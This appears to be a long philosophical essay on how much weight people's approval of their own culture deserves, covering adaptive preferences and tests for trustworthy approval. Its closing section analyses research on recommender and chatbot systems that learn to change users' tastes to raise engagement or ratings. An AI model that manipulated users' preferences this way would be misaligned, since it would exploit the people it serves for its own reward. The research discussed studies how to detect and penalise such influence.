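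Philosophers who write about "irrelevant influences" ask when a belief's origin should lower confidence in it. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) describes one of their standard examples, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that in some sense he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think it sound.

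The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought a person in this position could count himself lucky, because if his reasons are good, it does not matter that his upbringing happened to lead him to them. Vavova answers with a thought experiment. A woman watches a video, reads some data on pet therapy and goes home convinced that it works. The researchers then write to her that hidden images in the video primed half the participants to misread the data, and that they cannot tell her which half she was in. It would be absurd for her to reply that pet therapy does work, so she must have been in the lucky half. The researchers might also have been primed by somebody, but that is only a possibility, whereas the woman knows there is a 50 per cent chance that she was primed.

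Vavova draws a general principle from such cases. To the extent that people have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about something, they must revise their confidence in it as far as they can. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments and evidence for it. Cohen plausibly had such a reason. He considered the two universities equally good at training philosophers, yet their students tended to reach opposite conclusions, so at least one university must have been leading its students to a wrong conclusion.

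Roger White suggested that the origins of a belief are worrying only because of what else they reveal, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because able philosophers disagree with him, and his choice of university gives him no further reason to. Vavova replies that disagreement is only one sign of a bad influence. If a dictator had brainwashed the whole population, nobody would disagree, but a citizen who found out would still have reason to doubt what the dictator had taught. Similarly, the members of an isolated community may agree about everything important, but their agreement should not reassure them if they would have agreed whether or not they were right.

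By Vavova's principle, a woman who learns that she approves of arranged marriage because of her parents has reason to change her mind only if she also has reason to think that parents are poor guides on this subject. For example, parents may gain from arranging marriages, or equally thoughtful parents elsewhere may teach the opposite. She has to set aside only the disputed belief and the case for it, because setting aside everything her culture taught her would leave her with little to judge by. But her view of marriage probably depends on her views of duty, family and happiness, and a sceptic can dispute each of those too. Vavova acknowledges that the idea of independence needs more work.

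Some cases may have no clear answer. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about a belief's origin is worrying but doesn't justify giving the belief up. Yarandi thinks the believer may then have a practical reason to do something about it. The woman in the arranged marriage might reasonably keep her opinion for now and be more curious about how other people marry.

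### The critic was taught too

Everyone learns their values from other people, so if this were enough to discredit a person's values, it would discredit everyone's. A liberal visitor who pities this woman grew up in a society that taught him to value individual choice. Some philosophers justify the liberal state by appealing to personal autonomy, and Williams makes the similar point that the same historical forces produced both the liberal state and the modern idea of autonomy.

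Williams thought liberals could still keep their values. He considered it naive to treat one's convictions as products of moral reason alone, but he saw nothing in their history that would give anyone a reason to adopt somebody else's. However, he thought that liberals who regard their values as universal truths should explain why hardly anyone recognised them before the late seventeenth century. He complained that liberals have no "theory of error" of the kind that lets scientists explain why their predecessors went wrong.

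In *Whistling a Thin Tune*, Srinivasan argues that Williams holds science to a lower standard than liberalism. On her reading, he thinks that history vindicates a new outlook only if people on both sides have reason to regard the change as an improvement. Newton's followers had reason to accept Einstein's physics because it explains why Newton's theory works as well as it does. Defenders of the old French monarchy had no comparable reason to accept equal rights. But a believer in magic may have no reason of his own to accept modern science either. A requirement that liberals persuade every rival before they can claim to know anything would therefore apply to physicists too.

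Srinivasan finds a possible reply in Ludwig Wittgenstein's late notes. Before anyone had been to the moon, he imagined a community who believed that people sometimes went there, and wrote that "they are wrong and we know it". On this view, people whose upbringing has put them in touch with the truth have had good "genealogical luck". They can know that they are right even though they would have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere. Srinivasan admits that this reasoning is circular, like checking a watch against itself. She thinks the circularity is less objectionable if an outlook includes an explanation of why others do not share it, but many religious outlooks include one too.

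This reply may reassure people who really have been lucky, but it does not help an observer tell which of two communities has been lucky, because both can give it.

A society's own critics are in a similar position. Buchanan and Levinson ask how a critic can detect the distortions in an ideology that shaped her too, and suggest looking at people who managed it, such as the first British abolitionists. These "moral pioneers" tend to be well enough off to survive being shunned and influential enough to be heard. They are good evidence that an upbringing does not determine every judgement. But we call them pioneers because we agree with them, and their neighbours may have found it hard to tell them apart from the cranks that every society also produces.

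The argument would discredit everything unless we are strict about what makes a belief's origin suspicious. Medical students take it on trust from their teachers that dirty water spreads cholera. But if this were false, doctors would sooner or later notice that clean water made no difference, and the teaching would change, so the students' belief is sensitive to the truth. To discredit people's approval of their culture, a critic has to show that they would have learned to approve of it even if it had served them badly. This is plausible for some of what cultures teach about honour or obedience, but much less so for their methods of growing rice. It is also plausible for some of what liberal societies teach, so the visitor's pity may be no better as evidence than the woman's contentment.

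### How a society could produce the approval it needs

Theorists of ideology often make the stronger claim that societies produce the beliefs they need to survive. Rosen accepts the puzzle behind this claim, which the psychoanalyst Wilhelm Reich expressed by asking why most hungry people do not steal and most exploited people do not strike. The theorists answer that the structure of society leads these people to accept their position, and does so because their acceptance keeps society going. Rosen challenges the theorists to name the mechanism by which this happens.

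Biologists often give explanations of this form. Giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, and natural selection explains how this advantage could produce the necks. Rosen takes the comparison from G. A. Cohen, who defended Marx's theory of history. Rosen finds nothing like natural selection in the theory of ideology, and no good evidence that societies generally produce the beliefs that would preserve them.

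It is easier to explain why rulers believe in their right to rule than why the people who lose by it agree. Marx and Engels answered that the ruling class controls the means of spreading ideas. Rosen objects that this answer assumes the two classes have different psychologies, with rulers forming beliefs that suit their interests and everyone else passively absorbing what they hear.

People may also put up with a system they do not believe in. Rosen compares them to hostages who could overpower a lone gunman together but cannot find a way to coordinate. An observer who mistook their inaction for approval would have to explain how the gunman had won them over, when he had not.

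Long before Marx, writers had proposed mechanisms to explain why people obey their oppressors. In *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, Roberts, who considers the usual theory of ideology worthless, goes back to Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer who wondered why whole nations obey one feeble tyrant. La Boétie's answers were custom, trickery and corruption. People born under a tyrant get used to serving him, games and spectacles distract the common people, and many of those who see through this serve him for a share of the plunder. Roberts points out that custom cannot explain how free people first came to serve a tyrant, and that it can teach people to love liberty just as well. These mechanisms also affect testimony differently, since people born under the tyrant may praise him sincerely, while a courtier who serves for money may praise him without approving of him.

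The experiments on rationalisation supply other mechanisms, such as the tendency to think better of a restriction once it is certain. These work through individual people and do not depend on what society needs. A process closer to the giraffe's case could also make approval common without anyone planning it. A community whose children reject a custom will probably lose it, so the customs that last will tend to be ones that children learn to approve of. But people also drop customs that hurt them, and to that extent a custom's survival is some evidence in its favour.

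Rosen's challenge is therefore a stronger objection to the theory of ideology than to doubts about approval. A sceptic about approval only has to believe that members would approve about as often whether or not the culture served them well, not that the culture produces approval because it needs it. But this is also a claim about causes, so someone who makes it about a particular culture should be able to explain how its members come to approve, and why they would have approved even if the culture had been bad for them.

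### What approval is worth as evidence

Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Suppose an observer thinks a culture is equally likely to be good or bad for its members, and then hears one person's opinion of it. If that person is a discerning judge, they might approve of 90 per cent of good cultures and 30 per cent of bad ones. Out of 100 cultures of each kind, they would approve of 90 good ones and 30 bad ones. So if they approve of this culture, the chance that it is good is 90 out of 120, or 75 per cent.

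The table compares this judge with the insider from the four-step argument, whose approval barely changes the odds, and with two other witnesses.

| Witness | Approves if the culture is good | Approves if it is bad | Chance that it is good, if the witness approves | Chance that it is good, if the witness rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning judge | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Insider | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
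| Insider who may face punishment for dissent | 95% | 98% | 49% | 71% |
| Unsympathetic outsider | 20% | 10% | 67% | 47% |

An observer learns more from an ordinary insider's dissent than from another's approval. But more than nine in ten insiders approve, so an observer who asks one insider will usually learn almost nothing.

Dissent is informative in this way only if it is more common in bad cultures. If bad cultures punish their critics, hardly anyone in them may dare to complain. A complaint from the third witness would then make it more likely that the witness's culture is good, because people there seem able to complain. The outsider dislikes most foreign customs, so his disapproval is very weak evidence that a custom is bad, but his approval is useful evidence that it is good.

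A large number of supporters does not make up for the weak evidence each one provides, because people raised alike do not form their opinions independently. Suppose that 950 out of a thousand ordinary insiders approve. If their opinions were independent, with the chances in the table, the odds would be about 18 million to one in favour of the culture being good. If 900 approved, it would almost certainly be bad. A survey does not justify such confidence, because the same schools, stories and festivals shaped all thousand opinions. In the extreme case, where one upbringing settles everyone's opinion, a thousand supporters are no better evidence than one, and the observer is again only 51 per cent confident that the culture is good.

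Real communities are less uniform than this, so a second opinion usually adds some information. But a difference between 95 and 90 per cent approval could easily reflect how thoroughly two cultures teach loyalty rather than how well they serve their members. Dissenters' opinions may also not be independent, as when fifty people reject a custom because they follow the same preacher.

These calculations assume that the observer meets a random insider, rather than one the elders chose, and that people answer honestly unless they fear punishment. They also divide cultures into good and bad, but a culture may serve husbands well and wives badly. A husband's approval is then weak evidence about his wife's life.

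The approval rates are the hardest assumption to defend. To estimate them from experience, an observer would have to find out which cultures are good for their members without relying on the members' approval. Doctors can do this for nutrition and disease, but it is much harder for a society like Pettigrew's, which satisfies the wants it creates and leaves everyone healthy.

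## Which kinds of approval deserve more weight

A woman who has lived in two societies and prefers one of them knows more about the choice than a neighbour who has never left home. A man who stays in his community although he could easily leave gives better evidence in its favour than a man who would lose his children if he left. Philosophers have tried to turn differences like these into tests that an observer could use without first deciding whether the culture is good.

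### Experience of both lives

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill proposed that one pleasure is more valuable than another if all or almost all the people who know both clearly prefer it, and not because they feel morally obliged to. A contented fool may disagree with Socrates about whose life is better, but the fool knows only his own. Mill applied the same idea to women when he wanted them to be able to try other lives before anyone drew conclusions about what they wanted. The test weakens the premise that people judge their culture by standards it gave them, because someone who has lived in two societies has standards from both.

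Elster holds that knowledge usually lasts and resignation usually does not, and Nussbaum applies this idea to basic goods. She says that women who have gained better health and sanitation, or learned to read or stand up to violent husbands, do not want to go back, and that nobody could plausibly tell their stories in reverse. She takes this as a sign that they have learned something.

The direction of change matters. Suppose 100 people move from a village to a town, 100 others move from the town to the village, and ten years later a researcher asks them all which life is better.

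| What happened to people's preferences | Former villagers who prefer the town | Former townspeople who prefer the town |
|---|---|---|
| Most people got used to wherever they lived | 80 | 20 |
| Most people learned that the town was better | 80 | 80 |

The former villagers would give the same answers under either explanation, so only people who moved the other way can show which is right. Likewise, a woman's unwillingness to give up better sanitation is only half of the evidence, and the rest would have to come from women who had good sanitation and lost it. The German surveys provide similar evidence about income, because they covered people who became poor and found that most didn't get used to poverty.

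Nussbaum accepts that one item on her list of central goods, access to animals and nature, does badly on this test. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted that no life without it could be truly human. Some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought this a romantic concern while people were suffering. Nussbaum thinks that people who are used to nature can get used to living without it, and vice versa. She still believes it belongs on the list, but admits that we should be less confident of this. However, two-way change need not mean that anyone is badly off. Emigrants often come to like the local bread best, which is harmless, though it makes them poor judges of whose bread is better.

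Some women do go back, for example by leaving a job to stay at home or by taking up the veil again. Nussbaum replies that they have changed how they live but still think women should have the choice. She describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil. When a political lobby asked Khala to support compulsory veiling, she vehemently refused, because she thought men should restrain themselves instead of depriving other women of the choice.

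This is a good reply about Khala, but other cases are harder. Some women in Iran apparently did campaign for general restrictions, and Nussbaum answers that they are most unlikely to have foreseen how repressive the new regime would be. Mill made a similar argument. He admitted that many people who have enjoyed higher pleasures later sink into idleness and selfishness, but said that by then they had lost the capacity to enjoy anything better. Both explanations may be correct. But if everyone who goes back is treated as misinformed or no longer fit to judge, no reversal can count against the favoured life. A conservative could use the same reasoning to dismiss the women who refuse to go back. To avoid this, an observer should decide what would disqualify a witness before hearing what the witness prefers.

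Nussbaum also argues that regimes that thwart basic human desires tend to be unstable, and that this gives people's desires some weight in justifying her list. This seems too optimistic, since by Mill's account men had ruled over women for as long as anyone could remember.

### When the new life changes the judge

Experience can also change the standards a person uses to compare two lives. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes core parts of who someone is, including some of their core values. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who values self-direction and dislikes conformity but joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always take on their colleagues' values. Suppose that ten years later this officer is content and would hate to go back. The officer has known both lives, but police work has shaped the values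 they now use to compare them. Religious conversion can have the same effect. So when people switch from one way of life to another but not back, it is not necessarily because they learned something.

Pettigrew explains that asking which values a person would prefer to have often fails to settle the matter, because this higher-order preference can change along with the person's ordinary preferences. Consider the choice whether to adopt a child. Someone who now prefers to spend time with friends may also prefer to be a person with those priorities. After adopting, they may love being a parent and be glad to have become someone who does.

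Sometimes a single underlying preference explains both judgments. Pettigrew describes a person who likes rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. We might say that this person has always wanted whatever gives the most physical pleasure, and that only the body has changed. Hygiene fits this pattern because the Mahabubnagar women presumably disliked stomach pains even before the government programme, so they could judge their cleaner habits by a preference they already had. Pettigrew doubts that there is such an underlying preference in the adoption case, and it is hard to see what it would be for the police officer.

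Another approach, which Pettigrew favours, treats the earlier and later selves as members of a group and takes a weighted average of their ratings. In an invented example, someone rates life without children at 8 and parenthood at 5. If they adopt, they will come to rate parenthood at 10, and if they don't, they will still rate life without children at 8. Adopting therefore scores between 5 and 10, depending on how much weight the later self gets, while not adopting scores 8. Adopting scores higher only if the later self gets more than 60 per cent of the weight.

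Pettigrew recognises that the method leaves open how to choose the weights. The method is also a risky way to judge a culture, because it will favour a way of life if converts rate it highly enough, even when their later selves get very little weight. The culture may have taught them to rate it that highly. This is a version of Elster's problem with the fox and the fence, except that people now express enthusiasm to the official instead of resignation.

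Terlazzo draws a different lesson from transformative experiences, arguing that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good from another. Suppose a girl could grow up to be a deferential wife or a doctor. If she grows up deferential, at forty she may be better off in a quiet household than in a hospital, because the household suits her character. But when she was ten, becoming a doctor might have been better for her.

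If Terlazzo is right, the wife's approval of her own life can be sound and still be a bad reason to bring up her daughter in the same way. An observer should give her approval a good deal of weight when deciding whether to interfere in her life, but much less when judging whether the custom should continue.

### Full information

Few people have lived in two cultures, but many could learn more about other ways of life. Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy tried to work out what people would want if they had the facts vividly in mind. As Nussbaum describes it, the person reflects on the available information, free from evaluative language, rewards, punishments and the influence of anyone's prestige.

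The philosopher Peter Railton gave the idea a different form in the 1980s. He held that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and thinking clearly. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. An informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

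One test discounts approval that depends on false beliefs or on ignorance of the alternatives. If a girl despises schooling because her elders have told her it makes women infertile, her opinion gets no weight until she learns that it doesn't. Any values she still holds once she knows the facts do count, so an observer doesn't have to replace them with his own.

Susan Babbitt, a feminist philosopher, grants that full-information theories respect people without implying that whatever they choose is good for them. But she doubts information will help someone whose upbringing has damaged her sense of self. The usual example is the Deferential Wife, whom the philosopher Thomas Hill invented in 1973. She wears the clothes her husband likes and moves house when he wants to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* (2009), she believes women are at least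 men's equals in mind and body but that their proper role is to serve their husbands, and she is proud to serve hers.

She therefore has no obvious false belief about women's abilities that facts could correct. If someone vividly describes a more independent life to her, she may agree that another woman would enjoy it but see nothing in it for herself. In Babbitt's view, such a person lacks a sense of self that could support a full idea of flourishing. She may first need experiences or relationships that change how she sees herself. This seems right, but it means that correcting bad approval requires a transformation, and we have already seen that a transformation can make people approve of almost anything.

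A defender of Railton could answer that the wife's equal worth is a fact, so a fully informed version of her would know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that she may reason well and understand what it is for a person to have worth, but be mistaken about her own worth. This answer works only if equal worth counts as information. Her husband might call it an opinion, and no list of neutral facts would prove him wrong.

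Even accurate information can reinforce low expectations. Nussbaum reports the economist Gary Becker's argument that prejudiced beliefs can become true. If employers and teachers believe that members of a group are less productive, those members may get less education and training, and so become less productive. A girl from such a group who looks up what women like her earn will find an accurate but discouraging figure. She needs to know how she would do with proper training, but that may be unknown until someone like her has tried.

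*Brandt's Instrumentalism* identifies a choice facing all theories that test a desire by whether it survives knowledge of the facts. One option is to count a desire as rational if it survives for any reason. The Deferential Wife's wish to serve is then rational, because it does survive. The other option is to say that some desires survive because people recognise independently that those desires are rational. That would give us a reason to trust those desires, but it assumes the independent standard that the test was meant to make unnecessary.

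### Freedom to leave

People's conduct may be better evidence of their approval than what they say. Mill's condition for leaving the Mormons alone was that dissatisfied members could go elsewhere. People who can see other ways of living and have somewhere to go, but still stay, are probably not just repeating what they were taught to say. They are also less likely to be hiding their opinions, since those who secretly hate the place can leave.

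But people may also stay because they would lose too much by leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Baber's discussion of Srey Mom, a woman who had once been sold into slavery. When she had the chance to leave prostitution, she at least partly wanted to stay, and the community she could have gone to would have ostracised her. Baber argues that simply assuming such a choice is uninformed begs the question. An observer also could not infer from the choice that Srey Mom thought well of her life.

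Communities sometimes punish people who leave, for example by taking away their children or their land. An observer should ignore decisions to stay that depend on such penalties. Leaving can also mean losing something the person values, even if nobody punishes him. Someone who would miss his language and his brothers if he emigrated has a reason to stay, and that reason is evidence in favour of his community.

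The two kinds of loss sometimes overlap. The philosopher Sandra Bartky argues that girls absorb norms of femininity while their sense of self is still forming, so a woman who later stops conforming may feel like less of a woman even if nobody punishes her. Her attachment to the norms is real, but the upbringing that produced it also makes them hard to abandon.

The Amish of North America show how hard it is to judge people's approval of their culture by whether they leave. They baptise people as adults, and someone who leaves before baptism generally avoids the shunning that baptised members face. Most young people nevertheless join the church. This is better evidence of approval than the loyalty of older members, who would lose much more by leaving. But Amish children usually finish school at about fourteen, which limits how well they could do outside and makes leaving harder even if no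 one threatens them.

An observer can learn more about why people stay by watching what happens when leaving becomes easier, for example because of a new bus route, a scholarship or a change in property law. If hardly anyone leaves, attachment is the more likely explanation. Many departures would suggest that many people had been staying because they had to.

Departures also change who is left to survey. Suppose 60 of a village's 100 adults approve of its way of life, and 30 of the 40 who disapprove move away. Approval rises from 60 per cent to 86 per cent (60 of the remaining 70), though nobody has changed their mind. A survey of a community that is easy to leave should therefore include the people who left. They may have adapted to their new lives and come to disparage the old one, so their answers need as much scrutiny as anyone else's.

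### Criticism from inside

All the tests so far depend on some contact with another way of life. The political theorist Michael Walzer thought people could usually criticise a culture using its own values. In books from the late 1980s he praised the "connected critic", who belongs to a society and holds it to standards its members already accept. One of his examples is the prophet Amos, who told the Israelites that their festivals and sacrifices were worthless while they oppressed the poor. His listeners already believed that God had commanded them to be just, so Amos did not need to appeal to a foreign morality.

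Walzer thinks people can disapprove of their culture even though they get their standards from it, because societies generally teach better values than they practise. Hamida Khala, for instance, concluded from the value her tradition placed on modesty that men should practise it too. Approval deserves more weight when it comes from people who have listened to critics like her and can answer them than when it comes from people who have never had to defend their customs.

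An image from Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, suggests a reply to sceptics who worry that every value the critic uses came from the same upbringing. He compared people trying to improve their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on the others. In the same way, a woman can question her community's view of marriage using its ideas of fairness, and later question those ideas using something else, without ever giving up all her standards at once.

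This works less well when the values fit the practice closely. In the village of the self-starving woman, people might believe that men work harder, that women need less food and that a good wife does not notice her hunger. If someone pointed out that the villagers feed their small daughters as much as their sons, the villagers could remove the inconsistency by feeding the girls less.

*Political Epistemology and Social Critique* (Haslanger, 2021) objects to reflective equilibrium, a common method in moral philosophy in which people adjust their moral principles and their judgments about particular cases until the two agree. Haslanger thinks the method is biased towards the status quo if people add only uncontroversial facts to those principles and judgments. She is especially concerned with ideology, by which she means the shared meanings that guide people's practices when those meanings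 hide what is valuable or organise people unjustly. Someone can become fluent in such practices without noticing that they are practices, so their starting judgments may already be distorted.

She disagrees with Neurath's approach less than she seems to. She grants that the best we can do in any inquiry is to make all our beliefs cohere, including beliefs about history, science and society. She objects to doing moral philosophy with only a small part of those beliefs, and to treating it as a job for one person thinking alone. She also doubts that bringing a wider range of people into the discussion is enough, since people who suffer from a practice may know it well without knowing what is wrong with it.

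### Consciousness raising and indoctrination

Haslanger's alternative is consciousness raising, in which people in a similar position compare their experiences and come to see their situation differently. It often starts with what she calls a gut refusal, a feeling that something is wrong. This may be only a personal dislike, so the person discusses it with the others, preferably without the people who benefit from the practice. They ask whether the person is overreacting, has behaved badly or has just met one unpleasant individual. If they find a pattern, they try to describe it, explain its causes and test the explanation against the best available evidence. They make a moral claim only after doing this, and other people still have to weigh it against competing claims.

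One of her examples is the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black women who began meeting in the United States in 1974. They discovered that people had considered all of them ugly because they were clever. Each might have thought this was her own misfortune, but together they saw a pattern and invented the term "smart-ugly" for it. This process helps when people lack words for what they would object to, a problem the other tests mostly don't address.

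Consciousness raising can look a lot like indoctrination. A small group meets apart from its critics, learns a new vocabulary and comes away seeing the world differently. Haslanger says the change is "not easily reversed" but that this does not guarantee it is justified. She mentions neo-Nazis and opponents of vaccination, who may also feel they have woken up to the truth. Her view therefore counts against relying too heavily on Nussbaum's observation that people don't want to go back.

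Haslanger thinks the main difference emerges when people check the claims. Medical evidence can refute vaccine opponents' claims about harm to children, and nobody has to change a practice because of a false claim. The Mahabubnagar programme does well by this standard because anyone could check whether dirty water was making the women ill.

A group's approval also deserves more weight if the group could have reached a different conclusion. The questions in Haslanger's procedure are real only if the other members are free to answer that the complainant is overreacting. An organiser who has already decided what the women will discover may be teaching them something true, but their agreement adds little evidence. Haslanger's advice to meet without the people who benefit is sensible when women are afraid to speak in front of their husbands. But a group that never hears from anyone else can mislead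 itself, so it needs privacy at first and outside criticism later. Members should also be able to disagree without losing their friends, or the group may produce its own preference falsification.

These conditions separate consciousness raising from the crudest indoctrination, but they do not settle purely moral disagreements. Haslanger admits that evidence cannot refute everything a misguided group believes, and that her account is incomplete without clearer criteria for objectivity. Two groups of wives might agree about every fact of their marriages, yet one concludes that obedience is degrading and the other that it is a form of devotion. If both have listened to dissenters and checked their claims, the conditions give no reason to prefer either conclusion.

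It is also better at exposing unreliable approval than at confirming reliable approval, because people rarely form such a group unless someone is already unhappy. If women did meet freely under these conditions, looked hard for grievances about a custom and found none, their approval of it would be unusually good evidence. The women would be starting from their own complaints, whereas Khader's discussions with development workers begin from a shared idea of flourishing.

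### Learning where the approval came from

Another way to test approval is to tell people how they came to have it. Christman used such a test to decide whether a preference is a person's own, but it can also help to decide how much weight the preference deserves. Suppose the workers in a remote mining town approve of the company that runs it, then learn that the company owns the local newspaper. Some of them liked the company because they had read in the newspaper that miners elsewhere lived in misery. They now have reason to doubt this, and their approval may not last. Others liked the company because their houses were warm and it paid them on time. They know this from their own experience, so learning who owns the newspaper gives them no reason to change their minds.

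The test works because it exposes approval that depends on trusting a source that would have praised the arrangement anyway. It can do this only if the miners are told more than that upbringing shapes everyone's values. They need to know who influenced them, what that person had to gain, and whether they would have heard the same thing if conditions had been bad.

The same upbringing can also determine how people react, as it can in Christman's test. If the preacher had taught the miners never to question an employer's motives, they might not care when they learned who paid him.

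Approval can also fail the test when there is nothing wrong with it. A man who loves the songs of his childhood might be dismayed to learn that people tend to like what they have heard often, and might enjoy the songs less for a while, though the explanation shows no fault in them. Someone also has to choose which history to tell. One person could describe a mother's lessons in generosity as training in submission, and another could describe them as love, without either saying anything false. An observer should therefore be wary if approval survives one version of the history but not another.

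### Whether the tests can do without a standard of value

| Test | Approval it helps to rule out | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Experience of both lives | Approval from people who know only one life or get used to whichever they have | The new life has not simply changed the judge to suit it. |
| Full information | Approval that depends on false beliefs or ignorance of alternatives | The person values herself enough to make use of the facts. |
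| Freedom to leave | Loyalty that depends on penalties or on having nowhere to go | We can tell a penalty from the loss of something valuable. |
| Criticism from inside | Approval that conflicts with the person's other values | Some of those other values are sound. |
| Consciousness raising | Acceptance of wrongs that people had thought normal or their own fault | The group's sense of injustice is reliable once it has checked the facts. |
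| Disclosure | Approval that depends on not knowing its cause | The upbringing has not also fixed the person's reaction to learning about it. |

Using several tests helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of people who approve of a good culture pass any given test, and 50 per cent of people who approve of a bad one do. An observer who starts 50 per cent confident that the culture is good, and counts only the test results, should be 64 per cent confident after someone passes one test. If that person passes three tests that fail independently, confidence should rise to 85 per cent. But if the same loyal upbringing leads people to pass all three, the second and third results add nothing and confidence should stay at 64 per cent.

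The tests in the table are partly independent. Information can correct a false belief that disclosure would miss, and freedom to leave can reveal an opinion that someone would hide in an interview. But a person who has learned to think little of herself could know the facts, stay willingly, answer her critics and be untroubled by her own history. The Deferential Wife could probably pass every test except experience of a different life. If that experience changed her, we would have to decide whether she had learned something or only become a different person.

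We could decide this by saying that people have equal worth, and that a woman who comes to see this has learned something. That is a value judgment. The other tests also require value judgments, though less obvious ones, about which losses count as penalties or which facts are worth knowing. Nussbaum openly accepts this. She thinks people judge most reliably when they are free from intimidation, able to learn, secure from desperate want and respected as equals, and she notes that these conditions closely resemble goods on her own list.

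So any combination of the tests depends on some values, but it doesn't need a complete theory of the good life. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* presents a choice between accepting whatever survives a test and knowing independently what ought to survive. An observer can take a middle position by using the tests only as evidence. He needs some arrangements that he is already confident are good or bad, so that he can check whether approval of the bad ones fails the tests more often. Haslanger thinks we have such cases, since we know that slavery was wrong without needing a theory to prove it.

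An observer has some reason to trust a test of approval if it rejects a contented slave's approval of slavery and accepts a contented person's approval of clean water. The observer has less reason to trust the test's result for a devout household where everyone is healthy, nobody is afraid and the wife gladly obeys, because that household differs from both of the cases used to check the test.

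## AI systems that shape the preferences they serve

A video recommendation service usually treats people's viewing as a sign that it serves them well. But what people watch affects what they want to watch later, so the service can increase viewing by changing their tastes as well as by satisfying them. The same is true of ratings when a developer uses them to train a chatbot. The developer relies on approval that the chatbot helped to produce, just as a culture's defenders may rely on approval that the culture taught people to give.

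### How changing a taste can pay

Suppose a service plays music to one listener for ten periods, and we score her satisfaction in each period from 0 to 1, using invented figures. The service could play the folk songs she already likes, which she rates at 0.6. Or it could spend the first period getting her used to dance music, which scores 0.2, and then play dance tracks that she now rates at 0.9 but would have rated at 0.1 by her original tastes.

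| What the service does | Total by her tastes at the time | Total by her original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Plays folk songs throughout | 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Changes her tastes, then plays dance music | 0.2 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.3 | 0.2 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.1 |

Engineers train some recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. If the score is a listener's total satisfaction at the time, training will favour changing her tastes. Elster doubted that rulers could deliberately make their subjects content, but a process like this could make people content without anyone planning it.

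The change produces a higher total score only if the score covers enough periods. Over two periods the total is 1.1, compared with 1.2 for folk songs, but over three it is 2.0, compared with 1.8. A service that optimized its score only one period ahead would keep playing folk songs.

The same figures could describe a good music teacher whose pupil is bored by the first lesson and then comes to love Bach. Few people would tell the teacher to stick to what the pupil liked at the start, so the listener's original tastes may not be the right standard for judging the service, even though the service had not yet influenced them.

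### Whose preferences should do the judging

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result from a simulation. The simulated users tended to adopt tastes that the recommender seemed likely to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. The researchers then scored the choices each recommender led users to make against three different sets of tastes.

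| Recommender | Users' tastes at the time | Their original tastes | Tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for long-term results on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scored best when judged by the tastes it had helped to create, but its choices had no value when judged by users' original tastes. Training on all three measures reduced engagement by about 30 per cent and greatly improved the other two scores. That improvement was expected because the researchers trained for it. They also designed the simulation so that changing users' tastes would increase engagement. The simulation therefore shows that the incentive to change tastes can work as predicted, but not how often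 it does so on real platforms.

Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations to estimate how tastes would change "naturally". This removes the recommender's influence, but it does not show what people would want if nothing had influenced them, because a listener who gives up the service is still influenced by friends, radio and upbringing.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines the problem more generally. Researchers usually represent what a person wants as a fixed rule for scoring outcomes, called a reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change over time, partly in response to what the AI does. In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Scored by his preferences at the time, the first showing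 gets −100 and each later one gets 100, so turning him into a conspiracy theorist produces a positive total by the third period.

They also prove a theorem about simple cases in which the AI can change a person's preferences only once, and permanently. If the person's average satisfaction after the change could be higher than the best average available without it, a system that maximises satisfaction at the time will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The music service meets this condition because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

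The paper compares eight standards for judging what an AI should do when preferences can change.

| Whose preferences count | Where the standard fails |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It rewards making people easier to satisfy. |
| The person's final preferences | It gives no weight to their earlier objections to the change. |
| The person's initial preferences | It can hold people to views they would otherwise outgrow. |
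| The preferences they would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on those preferences, and can still reward unwanted influence. |
| Their preferences at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of those preferences unchanged | It may allow the AI to do almost nothing. |
| Their preferences now, ignoring all later effects | It still rewards quick forms of influence, such as clickbait. |
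| One set of preferences that somebody has picked out as correct | Somebody has to make that choice and defend it. |
| Every set of preferences they could come to have, each of which must rate the AI's conduct at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction passes. |

Relying on initial preferences can also leave people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that judged only by his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

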